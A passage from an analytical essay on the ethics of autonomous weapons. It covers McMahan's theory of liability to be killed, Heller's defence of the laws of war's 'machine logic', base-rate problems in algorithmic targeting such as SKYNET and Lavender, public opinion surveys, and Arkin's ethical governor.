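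McMahan replaces both versions with a view on which liability depends on moral responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm. Most of the invaders are responsible for such a threat, but a soldier who resists them is not, because she threatens only people who have made themselves liable. Whether a particular person is liable, and to how much harm, depends on several things:

1. how much wrongful harm will probably occur unless somebody harms him;
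2. how much he contributes to it;
3. whether he could have foreseen it, and whether he contributes intentionally, recklessly or negligently;
4. whether he has an excuse, and how good it is;
5. whether somebody else is more responsible;
6. how far harming him would reduce the danger.

| Person | Laws of war | Moral equality of combatants | McMahan's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript guarding a bridge for the invaders | Lawful target | May be attacked | Probably liable |
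| Soldier defending the invaded country | Lawful target | May be attacked | Not liable |
| Civilian taking shells to the invaders' front-line guns | Lawful target while he does it | May be attacked while he does it | Probably liable |
| Editor who campaigned for the invasion | Protected | Protected | Not liable |

In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, Lazar (2017) judges that McMahan and those who agree with him have radically undermined Walzer's defence of the traditional rules. It is harder to say whether anybody could fight by the revisionists' own theory.

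### How responsible is responsible enough?

In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010), the philosopher Seth Lazar presents McMahan with a dilemma about how much responsibility makes someone liable to be killed. If a little is enough, a great many civilians are liable, including people who vote, pay taxes or bring up the sons who do the fighting, and even the maths teacher whose pupil later needs the subject as a gunner. If it takes a lot, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable. Some have been misled by propaganda that would fool most people. Others had little choice, like the Iraqi conscripts who faced the death penalty for desertion during both Gulf Wars. Others contribute very little to the fighting. An American Nimitz-class aircraft carrier, for example, has a crew of more than 5,500 but carries only 60 to 80 aircraft.

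Few people would accept the consequences of either answer. A low threshold for liability would permit attacks on much of a country's population. Under a high threshold, even an army with a just cause would keep killing people who are not liable, because it can't tell them from those who are. Nobody should then fight a war in practice, even though wars might be just in theory.

McMahan replies that soldiers and civilians are not as alike as this suggests. A soldier who goes armed into a war zone is prepared to kill if he has to, and if he never has to, that is often only luck. The carrier's mechanics and engineers make it possible for the planes to fly, whereas one person's vote or taxes make almost no difference to whether anyone dies. McMahan compares civilians to the ordinary drivers in his neighbourhood, some of them reckless, and soldiers to a driver who intends to run McMahan over if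 he finds him. Killing voters would hardly ever stop an attack directly. It would work by terrifying the survivors, and McMahan thinks someone must be much guiltier to be liable to be killed for that purpose.

This reply seems right about civilians but is less convincing about some of the soldiers in Lazar's examples, such as a company that has finished its tour and is on its way home. Lazar also objects that McMahan's theory, which was supposed to respect each individual's rights, generalizes about all the soldiers on the unjust side, just as Walzer generalized about all the soldiers on both sides.

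McMahan accepts that some of these soldiers are not liable. He imagines a war in which about 95% are, and he thinks that knowing this may be enough to justify shooting an enemy soldier one knows nothing else about. He gives the example of a helicopter crew facing 100 people in uniform. The crew know that one is a civilian whom the others forced into a uniform, but they can't tell which, and they shoot all 100 one by one. McMahan thinks whoever shoots the civilian has made a reasonable mistake about who he is and has not violated the rule against intentionally killing the innocent. If so, a machine that fired at everyone in that uniform would do no worse in this respect than the crew.

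### What a machine would have to detect

To apply the laws of war, a machine would have to recognize things like uniforms, weapons, wounds, signs of surrender and hostile acts. It would need to recognize much the same things to apply the moral equality of combatants. On Skerker and colleagues' version, it would also need to recognize whether a group of insurgents generally obeys the rules.

McMahan's standard requires far more. A camera may show that a man is loading a mortar, which is evidence of how much he contributes to the danger, but not whether he believes he is defending his village or whether somebody has threatened his family. Lazar lists what soldiers would need to know about each enemy, including his personal history, how he came to fight, whether he is capable of responsible choice, and what he believes and intends. They would also need to know that their own cause was just.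 Lazar concludes that knowing all this is impossible in practice for people, who often struggle even to tell whether an enemy poses a threat, and better sensors would do little to change that.

Whether it is permissible to kill someone can depend partly on how many others are killed. McMahan imagines 1,000 people queuing outside his door, each of whom will kill him unless he kills them first. If they are all fully to blame, he thinks he may kill them all. If each is only very slightly responsible, he thinks he may kill one in self-defence, but that killing all 1,000 would be disproportionate. A machine that assessed each person separately and found each one liable would not detect that the total number of killings was disproportionate.

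McMahan himself thinks the law should treat both sides alike, because it is so hard to tell just from unjust combatants. A defender of autonomous weapons could therefore respond that people could decide whether a war is just, and the machine could follow the legal rules while fighting for the side in the right. In a war between uniformed armies, most of the people it killed would then be morally liable to be killed, as well as lawful targets.

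This is a sensible arrangement, but it makes the morality of the machine's killings depend almost entirely on which side uses it. If the invaders use the same machine and it follows every rule, it may kill only soldiers defending their country. On McMahan's view, none of those soldiers is liable to be killed, so the more accurately the machine identifies lawful targets, the more people it kills wrongfully.

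### White flags and toy guns

In his 2025 reply, Heller argues that the legal standard mostly doesn't require knowledge of people's intentions. Many critics think it does, and if they are right, even the legal standard is too much for a machine. Heller says the laws of war consist largely of binary distinctions, such as combatant or civilian and fighting or surrendering, which usually depend on visible behaviour. He calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks frightened soldiers could not obey the law without it. He adds that people are terrible at identifying what others are thinking, so they would constantly break a law that depended on it.

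Sparrow argued that recognizing surrender means recognizing an intention, because the signs of surrender vary between countries and military units. Heller replies that surrender depends on what the soldier does. The First Additional Protocol protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and the ICRC's commentary describes how this is done. On land, soldiers put down their weapons and raise their hands, or come out of shelter with a white flag. Aircrews waggle their aircraft's wings and, if possible, open the cockpit, and a ship stops firing and lowers its flag. A soldier who wants to surrender but keeps his rifle raised is still a lawful target.

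Heller is right that a machine needn't read minds to recognize these signs. But the ICRC introduces its list with the words "in general", and the Protocol also protects anyone who, in the circumstances, *should* be recognized as out of the fight. A man with two broken arms can't raise his hands, and a squad might surrender by throwing its rifles into a river and sitting down in the road. The list is a safe guide to when a machine must stop shooting, but it would be dangerous to infer from the absence of these signs that nobody has surrendered.

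A false surrender creates the opposite problem, and here Heller's comparison with people supports his argument. A soldier can't see a concealed intention to attack either, and the best evidence is often that the enemy reaches for the weapon he has put down. A machine can watch for that too, and because it has no life to lose, it can let the enemy get closer to the weapon before firing.

Civilians who join in the fighting are harder to classify. Under the ICRC's guidance, they lose their protection while they carry out "specific hostile acts" as part of the hostilities, such as shooting at the enemy, marking targets or delivering ammunition to the front line. The act must be designed to support one side, but Heller stresses that the ICRC means the act's objective purpose, not the person's state of mind. A driver who delivers ammunition to the front line is therefore taking part even if he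 hates the war.

However, an objective fact may not be visible. Suppose two men stand on a roof and film a passing convoy with their phones. One is sending the pictures to a mortar crew, and the other is sending them to his sister. Their acts have different purposes, whatever either man feels about the war, but look the same from the air. Someone could tell them apart by intercepting the messages or by knowing the men, and a machine might be better at intercepting messages. But this is no longer the object recognition that Heller relies on for uniforms and white flags. If doubt remains about a person's status, the law requires that they be treated as a civilian, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots notes. A machine can follow that rule only if it can estimate how uncertain its classification is.

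Heller partly concedes a case imagined by Human Rights Watch, in which two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The organization thought that a soldier would recognize the mother's fear and the children's game, but that a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

Heller considers several versions of the scene. If the guns are recognizably toys, the machine needs only to identify objects. If they look real but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", it needs to understand her language, which it may do better than a foreign soldier. But if the guns look real and she says nothing that clear, Heller accepts that a person would be better at understanding why she is afraid and seeing that the children are playing.

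Heller then makes the soldier more realistic. He is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just seen a close friend killed. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. He could still work out that they are playing, but Heller thinks he is now very likely to misread the mother's face, mistake the game for an attack or simply pull the trigger. The soldier's ability to understand other people doesn't help the boys if he is too frightened to use it.

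This is a fair reply, but the fact that the soldier may do badly doesn't show that the machine will do well. Heller's concession may also be out of date. In 2023 he thought that giving machines common sense would probably take artificial general intelligence, which he expected to be decades away. Current models can often correctly describe a photograph of children playing with toy guns, which is some evidence that they could recognize the game. In a war, though, they would have to deal with smoke, a bad camera angle and perhaps an enemy who had learned to imitate the game.

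Proportionality fits the "machine logic" worst of all. A machine could estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, but Heller accepts that it would have trouble judging the military advantage, or whether the deaths would be excessive. The legal scholar Elliot Winter has suggested converting civilian harm and military advantage into lives lost and saved. Heller doubts that this always works, because there may be no common measure for a city's water supply and a tank with four soldiers in it. He replies that human soldiers apply the rule badly too. Proportionality requires a value judgement that neither soldiers nor machines can settle from visible facts.

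### When targets are rare

A machine can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it picks out, if the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 people live in a region and 1,000 of them are liable to be killed. A *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories, finds 90% of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. Its list will contain 900 correct names (0.9 × 1,000) and 9,990 wrong ones (0.01 × 999,000), so only about 8% of the people on it are liable.

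If engineers cut the share of non-liable people who are flagged to 0.1%, the list would contain 900 correct names and 999 wrong ones. About 47% of those flagged would be liable, so an army that attacked everyone on the list would still wrong more than half of them.

The original classifier makes far fewer mistakes per correct identification when it is used on a uniformed unit, because almost everyone in the unit is a lawful target. Suppose 980 of 1,000 soldiers are lawful targets and the other 20 are medics and chaplains, whom the law protects. With its 1% rate of false alarms, the classifier would flag 882 lawful targets and on average 0.2 of a protected person, which is one mistake for every 4,410 correct identifications.

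The village with ten fighters and 200 civilians falls in between. There the same classifier would flag nine fighters and two civilians, so about 82% of those flagged would be fighters. That share depends on the ratio of fighters to civilians as well as on the classifier's accuracy, which helps explain why Heller can be right about conventional battles while his critics are right to worry about insurgencies.

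A patrol of soldiers with the same error rate would have the same problem. But a patrol meets dozens of people, not a million, and usually has some reason to suspect the ones it stops, whereas software makes it easy to search a whole population for suspects.

More checking can help a lot if the checks are independent. If a second test with the same error rates examined everyone on the original list using different evidence, it would keep 810 of the 900 people who are liable and about 100 of the 9,990 who aren't. Roughly 89% of the remaining names would then be correct. But if both tests relied on the same phone records, they would tend to make the same mistakes. A crude check helps much less. If all the liable people are men and half of the wrongly flagged people are women, checking only that each target is male raises the share of correct names from 8% to 15%.

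### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency has run a search of this kind. Its SKYNET programme looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The software compared the phone records of 55 million people with those of a handful of known couriers, looking for similar patterns of travel and calls. The programme became public in May 2015, when The Intercept published slides that Edward Snowden had leaked.

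According to the slides, one version of the program wrongly flagged 0.18% of people, or 99,000 out of 55 million, when its users were willing to miss half of the couriers. A better version reduced the rate to 0.008%, or 4,400 people. The number of couriers is unknown. If there were 1,000 and each version found 500, about 0.5% of the people flagged by the first version would have been couriers, and about 10% of those flagged by the better one.

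One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slides labelled a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, denied being a member. A journalist who covers militants will travel to some of the same places as their couriers and talk to some of the same people. SKYNET produced leads for analysts and did not fire weapons, and the slides don't show that anyone died because of a score.

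### Lavender

More is known about Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *Lavender*, published in April 2024, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They also said the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, but let them adopt its lists after checking each target for about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

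The legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a critical study of the system in June 2026. In an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak 2026), they explain that the system gave everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on information such as phone use, movements, payments and family ties. The software started with data on a few confirmed militants and measured how closely everyone else resembled them. Officers then chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Mistakes are hard to count with this method, because somebody has to investigate the people outside the confirmed group to find out whether they are militants or civilians.

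The Israeli military disputes much of this. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarizes a June 2024 statement in which the military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The military also denied that its tools selected targets autonomously, and said that being listed did not by itself make anyone a lawful target. *Stop Saying "AI"* reports that Israel has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet and insists that a human operator approves every lethal action. Stop Killer Robots, a critic of Lavender that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, agrees that the system was not one, because people decided separately whether to strike.

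Lavender's reported 10% error rate is the share of *flagged* people who were wrongly flagged, so it corresponds to the 92% of wrong names on the list in the example of the million people, not to the 1% error rate in that example. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people flagged were mistakes, and about two million people in Gaza were not militants, the system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of those two million. That would be impressive for software of this kind, but it would still have put 3,700 people on the list by mistake.

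The true error rate was probably higher than 10%. GreatReporter notes that the figure comes from the officers' account of an internal assessment, which no outsider has audited. It also depends on what the army counted as correct. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) mentions loose definitions of a military target alongside the error rate. If the checkers asked only whether a person had some link to Hamas, they could have counted a man who had never taken part in fighting as a correct identification.

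This problem is worse under McMahan's theory, which bases liability on what a person does, not on membership of a group. Lavender, as Woodcock and Rehak describe it, estimated how likely someone was to belong to a militant group or to be close to one. Even a perfect estimate would not show who was responsible for a threat. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. GreatReporter describes the organization's concern that such methods may treat frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, even though people whose homes have been bombed change both.

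According to Rehak, the army also lowered the threshold on days when it had hit its initial targets and still had aircraft available. If so, no single error rate describes the system. Suppose 20,000 people score above 80 and 95% of them are militants, while another 20,000 score between 70 and 80 and only 60% of them are. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 because aircraft are available adds the second group to the list, although nothing about those people has changed. 40% of the people added are mistakes, and the share of mistakes on the whole list rises from 5% to 22.5%.

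Some of the critics' other numbers are weaker. Woodcock cites the arms maker Elbit Systems' figure of 850,000 targets detected in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025, and says that such numbers suggest the army had targeted about half of the population and infrastructure or more. But real-time detections can include vehicles and other objects, and may count the same one many times. Rehak multiplies the 15 to 20 civilian deaths that officers were reportedly allowed to accept for each junior militant by the number of targets, and treats the result as a minimum. The limit is shocking, but actual deaths could fall below it, so the result isn't a minimum.

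+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* (August 2025) reports that by May 2025 an army database listed about 8,900 militants as dead, 7,330 of them for certain. DW compares this with the 53,000 Palestinians killed in the war by then, of whom the listed militants make up 17%. The other 83% includes bystanders who died in attacks on correctly identified militants, people killed in attacks that didn't involve Lavender, and presumably some fighters whom the army never named, so it is not an error rate for Lavender.

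Better records might not exist. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu* (2026), a report by Turkey's state broadcaster whose headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, says that according to +972, whenever the army killed someone the system had flagged, it recorded that person as a terrorist. The records would then count each mistaken killing as a correct one. The claim is hard to reconcile with the 2025 investigation, in which a source said that a specific piece of intelligence supported every death the database listed as certain. To measure the errors properly, investigators would have to take a random sample of the people Lavender flagged, including those still alive, and find out what each had done.

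## What people's intuitions show, and how much they count

Both sides of the dispute over autonomous weapons appeal to people's feelings, though few people know anything about error rates when they form an opinion. Critics cite widespread repugnance at the idea of killing machines. The Quillette essayist replies that this repugnance fades when the robot is defending a friend. Pollsters and political scientists have measured some of these reactions, and the results support each side less than it might hope.

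### The polls

In late 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked 18,795 adults in 26 countries about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Human Rights Watch had commissioned the poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of…* (2019), 61% opposed using them, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Opposition reached 78% in Turkey, but Israelis split evenly and half of Indians were in favour. Two years later Ipsos asked the same question in 28 countries, and 61% were again opposed, according to its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). In ten European countries, almost three in four people wanted their governments to work for a treaty banning the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019).

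Ipsos also showed opponents a list of possible reasons. In both polls, 66% of them agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. More than half worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and over 40% worried about technical failures. The opponents who chose the moral reason made up about 40% of everyone polled (0.66 × 0.61). The philosopher Richard Dean does roughly the same calculation in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022) and calls the result weak evidence of widespread revulsion. He also notes that the moral reason is nearly circular. Someone who says the weapons are wrong because machines shouldn't kill has mostly repeated that they are wrong.

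A newer survey suggests that wording matters a great deal. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). This looks much milder than 61% opposition, probably in part because the question described a *defence* system and "enemy units" rather than people.

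Jungherr and colleagues also looked at what predicted these ratings. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions lowered people's ratings of the autonomous system (standardized coefficient −0.17), while the belief that AI is good for society raised them by far more (0.74). That belief was measured with questions about topics such as economic growth and crisis planning, which have nothing to do with whether a machine wrongs the people it kills. But people who are optimistic about AI may also expect the weapon to make fewer mistakes, which would be a relevant reason to accept it.

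### What changes people's minds

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how much opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. In a study published in 2016, he asked one group of Americans a plain question about them, and 48% were opposed, 38% were supportive and 15% were unsure. He gave other groups more information, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In a talk covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said people's moral qualms also went away if adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

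Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz's study didn't measure conscience. This matters legally because the Martens clause, a provision of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Horowitz had concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the clause. Carpenter replied that conscience is about what people think is right, and that Horowitz had invited them to think about military advantage instead. Carpenter also complained that the scenarios he added all favoured the weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz answers that he told some people the weapons were no more effective than others. He never described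 them as definitely worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he wanted to see whether favourable information about the weapons could change their minds.

Carpenter usefully compares the case with torture. Some people will support torture if a survey tells them that a bomb is ticking and that torture works, but they may still think it does the prisoner a terrible wrong. Similarly, someone might believe that a machine wrongs the enemy soldiers it kills and still accept it in order to save fifty of her own side. Her support would rise without any change in her moral view. Asking only whether people support or oppose the machine can't distinguish her from someone who never saw anything wrong with it. Carpenter also argues that 50% of Horowitz's respondents stayed strongly opposed even after the favourable information, but this is harder to follow, since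 only 48% of those who got the plain question were opposed at all.

Carpenter would rather ask people a neutral question and let them explain their answers. Carpenter's 2013 survey did this and found that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, while most supporters wanted to protect their own forces and hardly any mentioned civilians. (Dean says the survey didn't ask for reasons, but Carpenter describes collecting and coding them.)

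Neutral questions are a problem because people fill in the missing facts for themselves. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, identified some of these assumptions. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed force in Nigeria that suspects a village contains an insurgent training camp. The commander can send a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose program does. Only 7% of participants who were told nothing about accuracy preferred the autonomous drone.

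Other participants learned how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. From the odds ratios that Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report, one can work out roughly how many preferred the autonomous drone in each group:

| What participants learned about the risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones equally risky | about 13% |
| Piloted drone somewhat riskier | about 61% |
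| Piloted drone much riskier | about 66% |

In a separate sample, 300 people who got no accuracy figures guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying its target, against 37% for the piloted one. If people elsewhere think the same way, many of those who told Ipsos that they opposed autonomous weapons were picturing a machine that misidentifies its target more often than not, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would think of a faultless one.

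Accountability mattered less to people's choice of drone than one might expect. Telling them that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In another sample, 57% thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose it. Few participants mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice in their own words, whereas more than half of the opponents in the Ipsos polls had picked it from a list. It seems to be a worry that people recognize when it is suggested to them but don't often think of on their own.

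Accuracy doesn't fully explain people's preferences. About a third of participants still wanted the pilot when the piloted drone was much more dangerous to civilians, and in the sample of 300, people who thought the drones equally risky still tended to prefer the pilot. Some of them may object to machine killing on principle, and others may not have believed the figures. To look for such a principle, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka went back to the participants a month later and asked, for instance, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They found limited evidence that people who cared more about dignity were less willing to use the autonomous drone.

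In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) draw a similarly mixed conclusion from two American surveys. They find that moral conviction is common among the public, but that people oppose the weapons for different reasons and some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially whether the weapons protect civilians.

### A faultless machine and a guilty target

The defenders' slogan depends on who gets killed as well as on how accurate the robot is. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, varied both factors in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of mistakes changed opinion in much the same way in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This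 is some evidence against the idea that people accept killer robots more readily when the targets are wicked enough. But an army that invades its neighbour is also an unsympathetic target, so the experiment compared two kinds of "bad people".

People's approval of a strike may depend more on what they know about the target than on how the target is labelled. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, reports that in two earlier studies of American drone strikes, support was highest among participants who were not told the target's skin colour, sex or role. People may therefore find a scene with anonymous "bad people" easier to approve of than the same scene with a nineteen-year-old conscript.

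None of these experiments isolates the claim the two sides dispute, which is about an accurate machine that kills only people who are liable to be killed. In the Nigerian scenario, civilians are at risk whichever drone the commander sends. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021) summarizes research in which people judged human and artificial agents facing life-and-death decisions. It concludes that people apply the same norms to both when asked how each should decide. That suggests people want a machine to make the choice a good soldier would make, but they could still think a soldier should be the one to make it.

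A better experiment would give each participant one of four stories. In two of them, a gunman is firing on refugees and only lethal force will stop him. Either a sniper or an autonomous weapon shoots him dead, with no risk to anyone else. In the other two, the person shot is an enemy conscript asleep in his barracks. The researchers would ask whether the killing was permissible and whether it wronged the man who died. They would not ask participants to choose between the sniper and the machine, because someone can prefer the sniper and still think using the machine is permissible. They would also need to ask how often participants think such a machine makes mistakes, since many won't believe it is free of error.

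Suppose 90% said that the sniper may shoot the gunman and 88% said the same of the machine, while the figures for the conscript were 60% and 35%. The defenders would then be right about the gunman, but they couldn't use that case to dismiss the critics' worry about ordinary soldiers. If the gap were 25 points in both cases, people would be objecting to the machine, whoever it killed. A last question could be how many extra civilian deaths people would accept in order to have a person decide. Most critics treat their objection as one that saving enough lives could outweigh, but no poll has measured how many lives the public thinks would be enough.

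### *Slaughterbots*

Until somebody runs such an experiment, both sides will keep relying on scenes that change several things at once. The best-known one on the critics' side is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners for a ban released in 2017. In it, a salesman shows off tiny drones that recognize faces and kill with an explosive charge. He promises his audience enough of them to kill the "bad" half of a city. Later, similar drones kill students at a university.

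The salesman's pitch is close to the essayist's question about good robots and bad people, and the film is an effective answer to it. But the drones in the film kill exactly the people they were sent to kill, and innocent people die because whoever sent the drones is a murderer. If human assassins walked into the same lecture hall with the same list, the scene would be about as horrifying. If the drones flew in to stop those assassins, most viewers would probably side with the drones.

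The essayist's scene has the same weakness. If the friendly robot were a friendly soldier, readers would approve just as readily of the shot that saves their comrade. In both scenes people seem to be reacting mainly to the victims rather than to the machine. *Slaughterbots* does dramatize a serious worry, that cheap and accurate weapons would make mass murder easier and that the buyer would decide who counts as bad. That is a reason to keep such weapons out of people's hands, but it doesn't show that the gunman has a complaint if a machine stops him.

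### Whether repugnance can justify a rule

In 2019 António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus objects that "yuck factors" are unreliable guides to ethics, because people can find harmless things disgusting and feel nothing about real wrongs. He is right that disgust isn't an argument, but nearly everyone in this dispute relies on reactions to cases at some point, including defenders of these weapons who expect us to agree that the sniper may shoot the gunman.

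A reaction is better evidence if people keep it once they know the relevant facts, and if it doesn't depend on morally irrelevant things. Repugnance at autonomous weapons is rather weak evidence by the first test, because much of it disappears when people hear that the machine makes fewer mistakes. Approval of the friendly robot fares badly on the second test, since which robot is friendly depends on where a person was born. Any repugnance that remains after people accept that the machine is accurate would be worth taking seriously, but nobody has measured it cleanly.

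Sparrow's argument that conventions partly determine what counts as disrespect avoids this problem, because revulsion then doesn't have to be evidence of an independent wrong. Purves and Jenkins reply that conventions should count only if they rest on sound moral reasons. Dean disagrees with both. He imagines an army that begs its enemy to send only white soldiers because it considers nobody else a worthy opponent. That request deserves no weight. But if the army believed that copper contaminates the soul and asked its enemy to use copper-free bullets that worked just as well, Dean thinks the enemy would have some reason to agree, even though the belief is a superstition.

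But it would be a weak reason. Dean compares it to a custom against touching strangers with the left hand, which nobody should respect while pulling a stranger out of a burning car. In the village with ten fighters, sending the patrol out of respect for convention would result in the deaths of three more villagers and two soldiers, a far greater sacrifice than changing bullets.

It also isn't clear whose convention should count. In Dean's example the people under fire ask for different bullets, whereas Ipsos polled whole populations, most of whom will never face an autonomous weapon. In the later Ipsos poll, 76% of Swedes opposed the weapons and 56% of Indians supported them. If the targets' own conventions decide the matter, then using a machine to shoot a Swedish sentry would be more disrespectful than using one to shoot an Indian sentry in the same way, which is a strange result.

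The physicist Mark Gubrud would make human control of violent force a principle in its own right. Governments could adopt it simply because people don't want to live in a world where machines decide who dies, without having to prove that a faultless machine wrongs anybody. The polls are relevant evidence for that purpose because they measure what people want. But Skerker and colleagues are cautious about relying on survey data, and the experiments are good reason for caution. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka expect that if autonomous weapons prove better than people at telling civilians from fighters, the public may start to demand them.

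## What moral machines have been built, and whether a good one would obey

The public can only demand autonomous weapons that tell civilians from fighters better than people do if somebody can build them. Engineers in machine ethics have tried writing moral rules into machines by hand and training machines on examples so that they find their own way of reaching verdicts. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, think written rules work best in limited settings, where designers can predict the situations that will come up and so engineers can check the system thoroughly before anyone uses it. The best-known attempt to write such rules for war is more than fifteen years old.

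### A gate in front of the gun

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist who expects robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do, designed the *ethical governor* with his colleagues in the late 2000s. They named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it puts every proposed attack through the same steps.

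1. The software turns sensor readings and mission data into plain statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". If the robot isn't certain enough about what the target is, it may not attack.
2. The software compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, taken from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
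3. It looks for at least one instruction that positively requires the attack. If there is none, it blocks the attack, even if the law would have allowed it.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other damage. If even the best one would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulator. In one test, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside its kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition protects the convoy, and an instruction requires the drone to attack convoys. The designers' invented figures rate a Hellfire missile 20% effective against a small convoy and a 500-pound bomb 90% effective, so the software considers the bomb. It rules out release points from which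 the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building until it finds one that spares both. It then permits the drone to drop the bomb, although the people in the taxi may die.

Nearly all the moral judgement in this case came from people. They ordered attacks on convoys, drew the kill zone and decided how certain the robot had to be. They also rated the military necessity of the target at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and wrote the table on which a 2 justifies low harm to civilians but not medium harm. If they had entered a 1, the table would have allowed no civilian harm, and the drone would have held its fire because no release point was safe for the taxi. At 5, the table allowed even high civilian harm.

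The look-up table in Arkin's governor compares the right things, expected harm and military value, unlike the one the Quillette essayist imagined. But whoever fills in the table still has to do the hard part, which is deciding how much harm a given advantage is worth.

The designers also assumed that robots would one day be able to tell combatants from civilians and report how certain they were. They gave reasons for expecting this, but the governor itself does neither. If the sensors misidentify a family's pickup and two tractors as a convoy, the governor will search for the best place from which to bomb them.

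In another test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. Many people would agree with that decision, but the rule would not have protected the soldiers if they had been burying their friend in an open field. A soldier who held her fire out of respect for the mourners would have spared them in either place.

The third step partly answers Shany and Shereshevsky's worry about machines that attack whenever the law allows, because the governor never fires on legal permission alone. But once someone has instructed the robot to attack convoys, it can't decide to let one go because the drivers look about sixteen.

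### What became of it

Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, far less than his earlier defence grants, according to Communications of the ACM. He suggested the amount might reflect how enthusiastic the Defense Department was about the subject. When the magazine asked whether the military would use his system, he said researchers hand in a project and "get little or no feedback".

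The project ended around 2010. In an interview with Weng, *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), Arkin said he had never intended the system for use in the field, though he hoped others would take up its core ideas. He thought it suited only narrow jobs, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper, in intense fighting between states, and not the kind of counter-insurgency in which fighters live among civilians. So the designer of the best-known moral weapon would apparently not have sent it into the village with ten fighters and 200 civilians.

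Arkin also gave the robot a version of guilt. If a strike did more damage than the software had predicted, the robot became less likely to use that weapon again in similar circumstances, and after enough bad results it stopped attacking altogether. Unlike the guilt Cogley imagined, Arkin's could only make the robot more cautious. His team left out learning in the field because they feared the robot would generalize about whom it could target.

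The most direct successor to the governor is a robot for people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. The disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that the carer can no longer read it and their relationship suffers. Arkin's group adapted the governor's software so that the robot steps in when, for example, the patient or carer starts to shout. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war.

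### What the rules leave out

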